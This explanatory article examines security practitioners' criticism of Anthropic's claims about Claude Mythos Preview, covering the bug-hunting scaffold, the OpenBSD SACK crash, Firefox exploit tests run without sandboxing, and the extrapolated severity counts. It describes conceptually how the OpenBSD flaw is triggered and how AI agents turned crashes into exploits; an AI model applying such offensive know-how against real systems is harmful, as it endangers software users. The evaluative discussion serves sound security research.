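# Cybersecurity practitioners' skepticism of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities

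## What did Anthropic claim about Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview is an AI model that Anthropic, an American AI company, announced on 7 April 2026 but declined to release to the public. It is a large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text and can then write prose and computer code. Anthropic built it for general use but withheld it largely because of its skill at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similarly powerful tools.

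Mythos Preview was the first model a major developer had called too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic's decision to withhold it unsettled banks and regulators and divided computer security practitioners. Some saw the model as a break with everything before it, while others saw it as roughly the next model they had been expecting. They disagreed partly because Anthropic had made several claims at once, and its critics did not all attack the same one.

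### The vocabulary of the dispute

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what it should not. An exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Many vulnerabilities are never exploited, because other defenses block the attacker or because nobody manages to write a working exploit. Modern operating systems and browsers have many such defenses, so an attacker often has to "chain" several vulnerabilities together before any of them is much use. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that one risk after Mythos was that turning a flaw into an exploit would become easier.

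Security people also sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A zero-day is still unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. An N-day is publicly known and usually has a patch, but it survives on machines whose owners have not installed the update. N-days are often no less serious than zero-days. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, points out that the patch itself shows an attacker where to look. Publicly known vulnerabilities generally get a CVE, a numbered entry in a shared catalogue. Coordinated disclosure, which comes before that stage, is the custom of telling the maker privately, allowing time for a fix, and only then publishing the details.

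Flaws differ in what they let an attacker do. Denial of service means crashing or blocking a system without controlling it. Remote code execution means running one's own code on another machine over a network, which is far worse. Local privilege escalation falls between the two and lets someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it ("root" access). A sandbox confines a program, such as a browser tab, so that a flaw in the tab does not expose the whole computer; an attacker who breaks the tab still has to get out of the sandbox. A severity rating grades a flaw, usually as low, medium, high or critical, by how easily someone could use it and how much harm would follow.

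Long before language models, researchers automated part of the search for bugs with fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of random input and watching for crashes. Fuzzers also worried people at first because attackers could run them too, but fuzzers are now a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues cite this history as a reason to hope that AI bug-finding will end up favouring defenders.

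### From the leak to Project Glasswing

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. The public learned of the model on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could search, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software, closed the store, and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

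The draft already contained the argument Anthropic would make in April. It called the model far ahead of any other AI in cyber capabilities and warned of coming models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. It proposed giving defenders early access as a head start. Apart from the safety case, it also mentioned that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

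On 7 April Anthropic published the announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026), the technical post by Carlini and colleagues, and a system card, which reports a model's abilities and safety tests. *Project Glasswing* named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the initial group at roughly 50 partners and said the company was adding about 150 more.

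Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. Its *System Card* (2026) states that the decision did not come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities. Anthropic made the decision based on its judgement of cyber risk, which is partly why the quality of the cyber evidence mattered so much to outsiders.

### How Anthropic searched for flaws

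Most of that evidence came from one procedure. A model on its own only produces text, so Anthropic put Mythos Preview inside a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that controls the model's input, gives it tools and checks its output. Carlini and colleagues rightly call their scaffold simple.

Anthropic puts the program under test and its source code in a container, a computing environment isolated from the internet and other systems. It then runs Mythos Preview there through Claude Code, its tool for letting a model read files and execute commands. In a one-paragraph prompt, Anthropic essentially asks the model to find a security vulnerability in the program.

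The researchers give each copy of the model, or agent, a different file to concentrate on, because copies working on the same project would otherwise tend to find the same bugs. Large projects have too many files for this to be efficient, so the researchers first have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. Agents start with the highest-rated files and work down.

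Each agent reads its code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to test the guess, adding debugging tools if needed. It then either reports no bug or writes a report with steps to reproduce the flaw and a proof-of-concept exploit, a small demonstration that the problem is real. A final agent is then prompted to confirm whether the report is "real and interesting". This check is meant to weed out flaws that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

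Humans then reviewed the results. Anthropic judged their severity, decided which to deal with first, and sent the most severe to outside professionals, who checked them before anything went to the software's maintainers.

The method works best on memory-safety bugs, where a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on these in part because a tool called Address Sanitizer detects such errors automatically and almost eliminates false positives, which are reported vulnerabilities that turn out not to be real. They also looked for logic bugs, such as a login page that lets in someone without a password, but acknowledge that they had no similarly reliable check for those. Address Sanitizer can confirm that a memory error happens, but not that an attacker could exploit it.

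### Claims about finding flaws

Carlini and colleagues' broadest claim was that Mythos Preview could find and then exploit zero-days "in every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user directed it to. Their oldest example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Several hundred runs of the model over FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found other bugs. The researchers did not rate the 16-year-old flaw as critical, however, and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

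Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of high-severity vulnerabilities, and its technical post says thousands of "high- and critical-severity" ones are still going through disclosure. The post is more careful than the announcement. It acknowledges that the severity ratings are uncertain, because the totals assume that the rate of agreement measured on 198 reports reviewed by human experts holds for all the reports.

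Anthropic also reported results on standard tests, including CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known vulnerability from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model. The gain is clear but smaller than a reader of the announcement might expect. Anthropic argued that such tests had become too easy to show the difference between the models. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic ran, in every attempt.

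Carlini and colleagues therefore turned to finding zero-days in real software. A model may remember an old bug from its training data, they reasoned, but it cannot remember a zero-day, because nobody has written about it yet. This argument is reasonable, but outsiders could not check most of the results, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched on the day of the announcement and publishing them would have helped attackers.

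As a partial remedy, the researchers published hashes, short strings computed from files that they kept private. Once Anthropic releases a file, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had that exact file in April. The researchers promised to release each file when disclosure was complete, no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the affected party. They acknowledge that until then a hash proves very little, because the file behind it could be empty.

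### Claims about exploiting them

Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview differed in kind from earlier models mainly because of its ability to write exploits. The company said Opus 4.6 was already good at finding bugs but almost never managed to turn one into a working attack by itself. Carlini and colleagues reported that the new model took hours to write exploits that expert penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, said would have taken them weeks.

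In one comparison, the researchers ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) across about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each got only one result as high as step three. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest steps and a handful at steps three and four, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs. The gap was wider in a test on the Firefox browser, with 181 working exploits against two.

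To test the model on N-days, which are already known vulnerabilities, the team gave it a list of 100 in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to write a privilege-escalation exploit for each. More than half succeeded. Carlini and colleagues published two of the exploits in full. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Both need a permission that most well-secured machines switch off. In a few cases the model referred to exploit walk-throughs that others had already published, so it may have relied on memory. The researchers doubted that this explained the results, because they had seen similarly sophisticated exploits for new flaws.

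Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model made almost all of their discoveries, and many of the exploits, "without any human intervention", by which they meant that no person took part after the initial request. People still picked the target, built the scaffold and wrote the prompt. They count among these exploits one for the FreeBSD operating system that gives a stranger on the internet full control of a server. The most serious browser attacks do not fully meet the definition, because the model produced the first stage alone but the researchers then worked with it to make the result more severe. In one case, they built a web page that could write to the core of a visitor's operating system.

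Anthropic also claimed that amateurs could use the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities. According to its post, Anthropic engineers with "no formal security training" asked for remote code execution vulnerabilities in the evening and had a complete exploit the next morning. The post does not give the number of engineers, the software they targeted or how often the attempt failed. The engineers also worked at an AI company and had ready access to the model and its tools, unlike ordinary members of the public.

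The post also reports failures. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit because Linux's other defences prevented it. The model did achieve local privilege escalation, in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two to four vulnerabilities. It also found a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

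### Claims about consequences for the world

Carlini and colleagues called all this a "watershed moment for security". In the announcement, Anthropic went further and warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". These forecasts depend on the claims about finding and exploiting flaws, but also on how attackers behave and how quickly defenders install patches, which no test of a model can determine.

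Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Other developers are improving their models in the same ways, so Anthropic expected that similar abilities should spread before long, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely. Turning a published patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. If it takes hours, everyone who is slow to update is exposed. Defences that mostly make an attack tedious would also lose much of their value, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly.

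Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to eventually gain the advantage by using models to fix bugs before software ships. They thought attackers might have the advantage until then if AI companies released such models carelessly. Project Glasswing was meant to shorten that period.

Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview, but it wanted to offer models of that class widely once it had safeguards it trusted. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Fable 5 blocks responses in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and in most cases passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Version 5.2 of both models followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same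 underlying model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply for cybersecurity or biomedical work.

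## What did Marcus Hutchins dispute?

In an April 2026 video, Marcus Hutchins, one of the best-known critics of the announcement, challenged Anthropic's first example, the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. He argued that Anthropic had spent up to $20,000 on a search that produced a crash. He was right about the crash, but his argument is much weaker against Anthropic's other evidence, some of which involved full control of a machine.

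Hutchins is a British security researcher, also known as MalwareTech. In 2017 he stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. He writes in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers, but its kill switch kept it from encrypting more than a couple of hundred thousand. He had written malware before he decided, as he told SecurityWeek, to "cut ties and look for a legitimate job". He is now principal threat researcher at Expel, a firm that monitors other companies' networks for intruders.

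Hutchins was already a critic of claims about AI. According to Red Hot Cyber's *AI and Security* (2026), in autumn 2025 he disputed an MIT study that linked 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, and the university later removed the study from its website. In August 2025 he had published an essay called "Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too" on his blog, *MalwareTech* (2026). He also knew the subject well. The same blog has his analyses of flaws in the Windows kernel and in a firewall driver that an attacker could reach over a network, which are broadly the same kind of bug as the one in OpenBSD.

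### His arguments

Kevin Beaumont, another British security researcher, published a written summary of the video. It said that Anthropic's "flagship" vulnerability had cost $20,000 to find, that the company had only managed to cause a crash, and that in more than 99% of cases this class of flaw never leads to remote code execution. Beaumont added his own view that Anthropic had spent venture capital money on a crash, which "isn't the end of the world".

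Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security news site, reported the same technical objection on 16 April, along with others from Hutchins. He questioned what the $20,000 measured, and argued that flaws go unfixed mainly because nobody has much incentive to look for them and that attackers mostly get in through phishing anyway. The last two points could be true however good the model is.

Hutchins was more cautious in May, in a discussion with two Expel colleagues. Garrison (2026) published the transcript in *Claude Mythos and AI exploit development*. Hutchins said that he had not had a chance to try Mythos Preview and did not really know what he was looking at. He thought there was "probably" an advance, but that outsiders did not have the data to tell how large. He complained that it is easy for a company to praise its new product and then add that "you can't see it because it's just too good". His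 complaint was about missing evidence, and it leaves open whether the model is as good as Anthropic claimed.

### How the OpenBSD bug works

Computers use a protocol called TCP to send each other data reliably over the internet. The sender numbers the data, and the receiver reports what has arrived so the sender can resend whatever is missing. Originally, the receiver could report only the data that arrived before the first gap. If the third of ten packets got lost, the sender had to resend the third and everything after it. Selective acknowledgement, or SACK, lets the receiver also report what arrived after the gap. Engineers proposed it in 1996, and OpenBSD added it in 1998.

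To use these reports, OpenBSD's kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps a list of gaps, called holes. Suppose it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the other machine has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The list contains one hole, from 11 to 14. When another report arrives, the kernel shrinks or deletes any holes that the report fills. If the report reveals a new gap further on, the kernel adds a new hole to the end of the list.

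Carlini and colleagues describe two mistakes in this code. First, the kernel checked that the end of a reported range made sense but did not check the start, which is usually harmless. Second, the step that attaches a new hole assumed that the list still had a last item. If a single report deleted the only hole and also required a new one, there would be nothing to attach the new one to.

That looked impossible, because the start of the reported range would have to be both at or before the start of the hole and after the highest byte already confirmed. But TCP's sequence numbers restart at zero after about four billion, so a small number can come after a large one. To allow for this, OpenBSD subtracted the second number from the first and treated the first as earlier if the result was negative.

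A toy counter that runs from 0 to 15 and then starts again shows how this can go wrong. The computer interprets the results of its subtractions as signed numbers from -8 to 7, and treats one number as earlier than another if subtracting the second from the first gives a negative result. 9 - 1 = 8, which it interprets as -8, so it treats 9 as earlier than 1. 2 - 9 = -7, so it also treats 9 as later than 2. If the hole starts at 1 and the highest confirmed byte is 2, then 9 meets both of the conditions that no number was supposed to meet together.

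The method works as long as the two numbers are less than half the counter's span apart, as they always are in legitimate traffic. Because the kernel did not check the start of the range, an attacker could supply a number further away. The kernel would then delete its only hole and try to attach the new one through a null pointer (a stored memory address that leads nowhere), which crashed the machine.

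OpenBSD (2026) released a three-line fix on 25 March, thirteen days before Anthropic's announcement. Two new lines reject a report that starts too early, and one changed line checks that the list has a last item before the kernel uses it. Just below that line, a programmer wrote in a comment that the last item is "not NULL", the assumption that had turned out to be false.

In September Hutchins argued that AI models find zero-days by looking for variations on insecure code patterns that human researchers have documented over some fifty years. The OpenBSD bug fits that description fairly well, since missing checks, numbers that wrap around and null pointers are all well-documented problems. But finding it also required noticing that a harmless omission in one place made a supposedly unreachable step reachable in another. Most human bug-hunters also work with known patterns, so his argument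 seems to show that the model's work isn't magical more than it shows that the work isn't good.

### A crash, but how bad a crash?

Hutchins called the flaw a null pointer dereference, an attempt to use a pointer that points to nothing. OpenBSD's patch confirms this. To take over a machine, an attacker usually has to get chosen data into a useful part of its memory. This flaw makes the kernel write to an address near zero, in a region that modern operating systems normally leave empty so that such an error stops the program immediately. When the error is in the kernel, the whole machine crashes.

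There have been exceptions on some older systems, where an attacker who could already run a program on the machine could place data at address zero and use the bug to take control instead of only causing a crash. A stranger on the internet does not have that access. Beaumont gave no source for the 99% figure, which is probably best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb, but the general point is sound.

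Anthropic had disclosed all of this. Carlini and colleagues described the flaw as a denial of service from the start. They also wrote that it was the most critical vulnerability they had found in OpenBSD after a thousand runs. This supports Hutchins's argument more than Anthropic's, because it means that the company was not holding back a worse flaw and that a thousand runs had not produced a way for a stranger to take over an OpenBSD machine.

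However, OpenBSD is an unusually hard target. Michael Plura noted in *OpenBSD 7.9*, for the German technology site heise, that its developers count only two remotely exploitable holes in the standard installation in about 30 years. Plura also asked whether the bug was as dramatic as Anthropic had made it look, since the developers had released the patch as a "reliability fix".

The reliability label shows that OpenBSD's developers agreed with Hutchins about what kind of flaw this was, but not how much damage it could have done. On its list of patches, OpenBSD gave the same label in March to another null-pointer denial of service, in a library called libexpat. In April it used "security fix" for a repair that dealt with a null pointer and an out-of-bounds read, where a program reads memory that it should not. The developers apparently tend to file pure crashes under reliability.

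The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP, without a password and as often as they liked. Carlini and colleagues thought repeated crashes might bring down company networks or core internet services. Many OpenBSD users run it on firewalls, and when a firewall goes down, everyone behind it can lose their connection. But Plura thought it likely that nobody had ever used the flaw in practice. A crashed machine also restarts, whereas an intruder with full control can stay for months and steal data.

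Plura nevertheless called it "an impressive bug", and this is the better defence of Anthropic's example. Anthropic meant the example to show that the model could find something people had missed, and the flaw had survived for 27 years in a system whose developers are known for checking their code. Random testing was also unlikely to find it, because a test would have needed a starting number more than two billion away from the real gap.

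The flaw's age is an imperfect measure of how hard it was to find. Nobody knows how many people had studied those lines closely, and researchers get much less money or fame for finding a crash than for finding a way to take over a machine. Hutchins's point about incentives might therefore partly explain why the flaw went unfound for 27 years. Its age also doesn't prove that only Mythos Preview could have found it, and others soon tried much smaller models on the same code.

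### What did the search cost?

The thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the crash. The run that found the crash cost under $50, so one could quote either $50 or $20,000 as the price of that discovery.

Carlini and colleagues warned against using the smaller number, which "only makes sense with full hindsight" because nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. They were right, so Hutchins's figure is the more accurate one for anyone who wants a flaw this serious in OpenBSD. But the same search also produced other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, it cost roughly $500 per finding. That average is not very informative, because Carlini and colleagues said only that none of the others was as critical as this one.

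Even $20,000 is a rough estimate, because it rests on one success. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of finding the crash, a team that paid for a thousand runs would miss it about 37% of the time and find it within the first hundred runs about 10% of the time. Carlini and colleagues also do not mention what it cost to employ the people who built the scaffold and checked the results.

Hutchins's point about venture capital is less clear, because two accounts of it differ. In Beaumont's summary, the $20,000 is investors' money that Anthropic spent on a crash. According to Red Hot Cyber, Hutchins said the figure reflects what Anthropic charges outside customers for tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill), not what it pays to run its computers. The site adds that the processing cost "could be lower" because of venture funding.

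This reasoning is not quite consistent. If investors are subsidising the price, the true cost is higher than $20,000 and the search looks less cost-effective. The true cost would be lower if Anthropic's price included a substantial profit, but venture funding is no reason to think it does. The report may have misstated his point. In May Hutchins mentioned only that Anthropic had released "small slivers" of information about costs and types of flaw, which does not settle the question.

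A subsidy matters less than it might appear to, because attackers and defenders care about what they pay and would notice the subsidy only when it ended and prices went up.

Hutchins himself used customer prices in September to estimate the cost of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In that test, Mythos Preview fully took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. He estimated that each attempt cost $2,500 to $12,500, or about $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and argued that a criminal could easily hire several people for that money. He was right to include the failed attempts in the cost per success, as he had with OpenBSD.

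The top of his range is probably too high. It prices every token as text the model wrote, which by his figures costs five times as much as text it reads. An AI agent working through a network usually reads far more than it writes. Hutchins also acknowledged that the success rate was still rising as the token budget grew.

### The examples that did not end in a crash

Hutchins could have taken his main objection further. Carlini and colleagues described three newly found bugs in detail to show how well the model could find bugs, but none gave an attacker control. The three were the OpenBSD crash, the FFmpeg flaw, and a flaw in virtual-machine software that an attacker could easily use to crash the host computer, disrupting other customers on it.

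The FreeBSD and Linux exploits in Anthropic's evidence gave the model full control of a machine, so the objection that such flaws usually end in a crash does not apply to them. A critic would have to ask instead whether the targets were realistic, how much help the model had, or whether anyone outside Anthropic could repeat the results.

The OpenBSD example can mislead people. Someone who read that Mythos Preview could exploit zero-days "in every major operating system", and then saw OpenBSD as the first example, might wrongly think the model could take over OpenBSD. People might also think Anthropic had evidence only of crashes if they heard only Hutchins's reply.

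In the Expel discussion, Hutchins also said that Anthropic had given "not a whole lot of information" about how Mythos Preview compared with Opus. This was too harsh as a general criticism, because Carlini and colleagues had published scores for both models on the open-source projects and on Firefox. But the criticism was fair for OpenBSD. They gave no OpenBSD result for Opus 4.6, so readers could not tell how much of the discovery was due to the new model and how much to trying a thousand times.

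## Were the Firefox exploits a fair test?

Anthropic compared how well its models could write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts. Critics soon objected, correctly, that the engine had been running without the browser's defences, that Opus had found the flaws, and that nearly all the successes used the same two bugs. The test was still a reasonable comparison of the models, but it shows little about how easily anyone could break into an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

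### From a crash to an exploit

The experiment began with Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks. Anthropic then asked it to exploit the bugs it had reported. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes about 350 attempts, with varied hints about where to look. Opus succeeded in two cases, and five other Claude models never succeeded.

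In one of the two successes, Opus exploited a flaw that let a program make the engine mistake a number for an object's memory address, or the reverse. Opus started from a crash in which the engine received the number 4 and tried to use memory at address 4. From this it built one tool that revealed an object's location in memory and another that made the engine treat a number of its choosing as an object. With these it could read and write memory as it liked, and eventually run its own code.

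For Mythos Preview, Anthropic turned the experiment into a standard test. Each model received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories. It made five attempts per category, 250 in all, to write an exploit that read a secret file and copied it to another directory, which JavaScript alone cannot do. A full exploit scored 1, partial control 0.5 and no progress 0. The prompt named one category as a starting point, but choosing the most promising bug was part of the task.

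Carlini and colleagues reported 181 full exploits and 29 cases of partial control without giving the number of attempts. With 250 attempts, the rates are 72.4% for full exploits and 84.0% for at least partial control. The two Opus successes they cited for comparison came from the earlier experiment, which had more attempts and different prompts. This makes little difference, because Opus also scored two out of 250 (0.8%) on the new test.

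### The missing browser

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a full attack on Firefox needs one exploit to take over the process that runs the web page and another to escape the sandbox around it.

Anthropic tested only the takeover. It ran SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, as a stand-alone program set up to resemble the page's process, without the browser's sandbox or other extra defences.

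The day after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that turning off sandboxing had made exploiting Firefox much easier than in real life, so the result was more a proof of concept than an immediate threat. The computer scientist Cal Newport reported in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the security researcher Philo Groves also objected to the disabled security features. A blog post, *Claude Mythos "Zero-Days"* (2026), compared the result to boasting about a car's top speed after removing the brakes. The post also gave 84.0% as the rate of full code execution, but that figure includes partial control.

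Anthropic had disclosed the setup. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote in March that Opus's exploit worked only with some browser defences removed, and the system card describes the missing sandbox in the main text, but Carlini and colleagues put it in a footnote. Further down, they wrote that "All exploits we discuss in this post are on the fully hardened system". They probably meant the zero-day exploits, since the sentence comes at the start of the section on those. Taken literally, it contradicts their footnote and fits poorly with the two published Linux exploits, which need a special permission. Marcus and Groves were right to draw attention to the footnote.

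*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, gives two practical reasons to test the JavaScript engine alone. Exploits can be checked simply and reliably this way, and the engine is the most common entry point in real attacks on browsers. Anthropic also had few alternatives. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public test of exploit writing was hard enough for Mythos Preview in April. ExploitBench, which leaves more defences switched on, came later.

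Anthropic's evidence that the model could get past a browser's sandbox came from its separate work on zero-days. Carlini and colleagues say that one browser exploit chained four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. If so, the model could escape a sandbox, which the Firefox test left out. But outsiders could not inspect the browser exploits in April.

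But the system card also reports that outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, and the model found no new way out. This was probably not a browser sandbox, and Anthropic says more computing effort might have improved the testers' results. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that can take over the engine can also take over the computer.

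### Flaws that Opus had already found

Groves also objected, as Newport reports it, that the attack built on crashes Opus had found earlier. *Claude Mythos "Zero-Days"* called these crashes a "cheat sheet". Giving both models the same crashes is a strength in a test of exploit writing, because otherwise a model that happened to find easier bugs would have looked better at exploiting them. It would be a serious problem if the 181 exploits were meant to show that Mythos Preview could find flaws. The choice of bugs is also unlikely to have put Opus at a disadvantage, since it had found them itself.

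There is separate evidence about finding flaws in Firefox. For example, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's statement that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified 271 vulnerabilities.

The crashes saved the model a lot of work. Xiao and colleagues call producing a crash "one of the hardest steps" in creating an exploit. If the model started from Mozilla's published fix, it would have to produce the crash first, so 72.4% probably overstates how often it would succeed.

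*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also raised the possibility that Mythos Preview had learned about the bugs in training, since Mozilla had already fixed them. This seems unlikely, because Firefox 148, which contained the fixes, came out on 24 February, the day Anthropic began using an early version of the model internally. Some fixes had appeared in Mozilla's public source code a few weeks before, so the timing does not completely rule this out. Prior exposure to the bugs is a bigger concern for later models, because in March Anthropic published a detailed account of how Opus had exploited one of them.

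### Two bugs behind most of the successes

Anthropic itself reported the most important limit on the result. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different category. The company therefore ran the test again without crashes from those two. The system card shows the scores in charts, and a web page titled *Firefox 147* gives them as numbers:

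| Model | Full exploit, all bugs | Full or partial, all bugs | Full exploit, two bugs removed | Full or partial, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

*Against credulous AI hype* cited the fall to 4.4% when it criticised the podcaster Rob Wiblin for writing that Mythos could turn a Firefox bug into a way to do "something really bad" 72% of the time. The criticism was fair because the 72% is a share of attempts, not of bugs, and the exploits copied a file inside a test container.

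The fall to 4.4% is less damning than it looks, though, because removing the bugs a model successfully exploited would lower any model's score. Anthropic also did not report how many of the remaining bugs were exploitable, so nobody can tell how far 4.4% is from the best possible score. Without the two bugs, Mythos Preview rarely gained full control, but it still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, about eleven times as often as Opus.

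Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs, as some accounts of the test claimed. Its combined score rose from 4.4% to 12.0%, ahead of Opus but far behind Mythos Preview. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that Sonnet had identified the two bugs as promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly when those two were unavailable.

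Some of the rise may also be noise. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists a score of 8.8% for Sonnet 4.6 on the test with all the bugs, twice the April figure. Gaps of a few percentage points between the weaker models therefore mean little, but the gap between any of them and Mythos Preview is far too large to be noise.

### What the number 181 measures

The 181 successes measure how reliably Mythos Preview could produce an exploit when at least one suitable bug was available. It needed an average of about 1.4 attempts per full exploit, while Opus 4.6 needed 125. A model that usually succeeds on the first or second try is cheaper for attackers to use and needs less supervision.

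But an attacker needs only one good exploit for a bug to attack many vulnerable machines, so more exploits for the same bug add almost nothing. The models differed much less in the number of bugs they exploited. According to the system card, Mythos Preview used four different bugs to run its own code, and Opus used one.

The 181 exploits therefore amount to a few ways to take over the engine of an old version of Firefox, not 181 separate ways into the browser. Each of those few would still need a sandbox escape to work in the real browser. Mozilla had already fixed all of these flaws in Firefox 148, and its fixes for two of them were enough to stop nearly all 181 exploits. The repeated attempts give a good estimate of how the model does on those two bugs, but they are a poor guide to how it would do on a new one.

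Xiao and colleagues used a better count in June. They took 18 security fixes for Firefox's engine and gave each model the published code change and the engine from before and after each fix. The models had to work out for themselves how to cause the crash. If a model succeeded, it got three attempts to turn the crash into an exploit that worked only on the unfixed version. The researchers then removed duplicates.

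Mythos Preview caused the right crash for 14 of the flaws and wrote eight distinct exploits, the first in just under an hour. The newer Opus 4.8 wrote two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each. Mythos Preview's eight-to-one advantage over Opus 4.6 is still large, but much smaller than 181 to two.

This largely resolves the objections about the two bugs and the ready-made crashes. The objection about the sandbox remains, because Xiao and colleagues again tested the engine on its own. Their sample was also small, and some of the Firefox flaws in it may have been in the April test too, since 15 of the 18 fixes came out in Firefox 148.

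Three days later the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement at writing exploits, but that its advantage at finding flaws was less certain. Epoch left the June results out of its index of cyber ability, partly because the highest achievable score was unclear.

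Anthropic kept using the April test for later models, still without the sandbox. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, it reported full exploits in 221 of 250 attempts by Mythos 5, 131 by Opus 5 and 22 by Opus 4.8. It did not report how many different flaws those exploits used.

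## Did the evidence support "thousands" of severe flaws?

In April, Anthropic had not shown that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities (those rated high or critical). It had estimated the number from 198 reports that experts had checked, which were not a random sample. A much larger check in May showed that the model had rated many flaws too severely, but that the number of severe ones was probably in the thousands anyway. Outsiders can still inspect only a small share of the flaws.

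### From 198 reports to thousands

By the time of the announcement, outside professionals had reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. Carlini and colleagues wrote that these reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. If the remaining findings held up equally well, they reasoned, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

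A sample of 198 reports is large enough for a rough estimate. If Anthropic had drawn the reports at random, the standard error would be the square root of 0.89 × 0.11 / 198, or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true rate of agreement would probably be between 85% and 93%.

But Anthropic sorted the findings first and sent reviewers the most severe ones rather than a random sample. Those were probably also among the easiest to rate, since reviewers are less likely to disagree about a flaw that plainly gives an attacker full control than about one an attacker might not be able to reach. The margin of error does not account for this, and a bigger sample chosen the same way would have the same problem.

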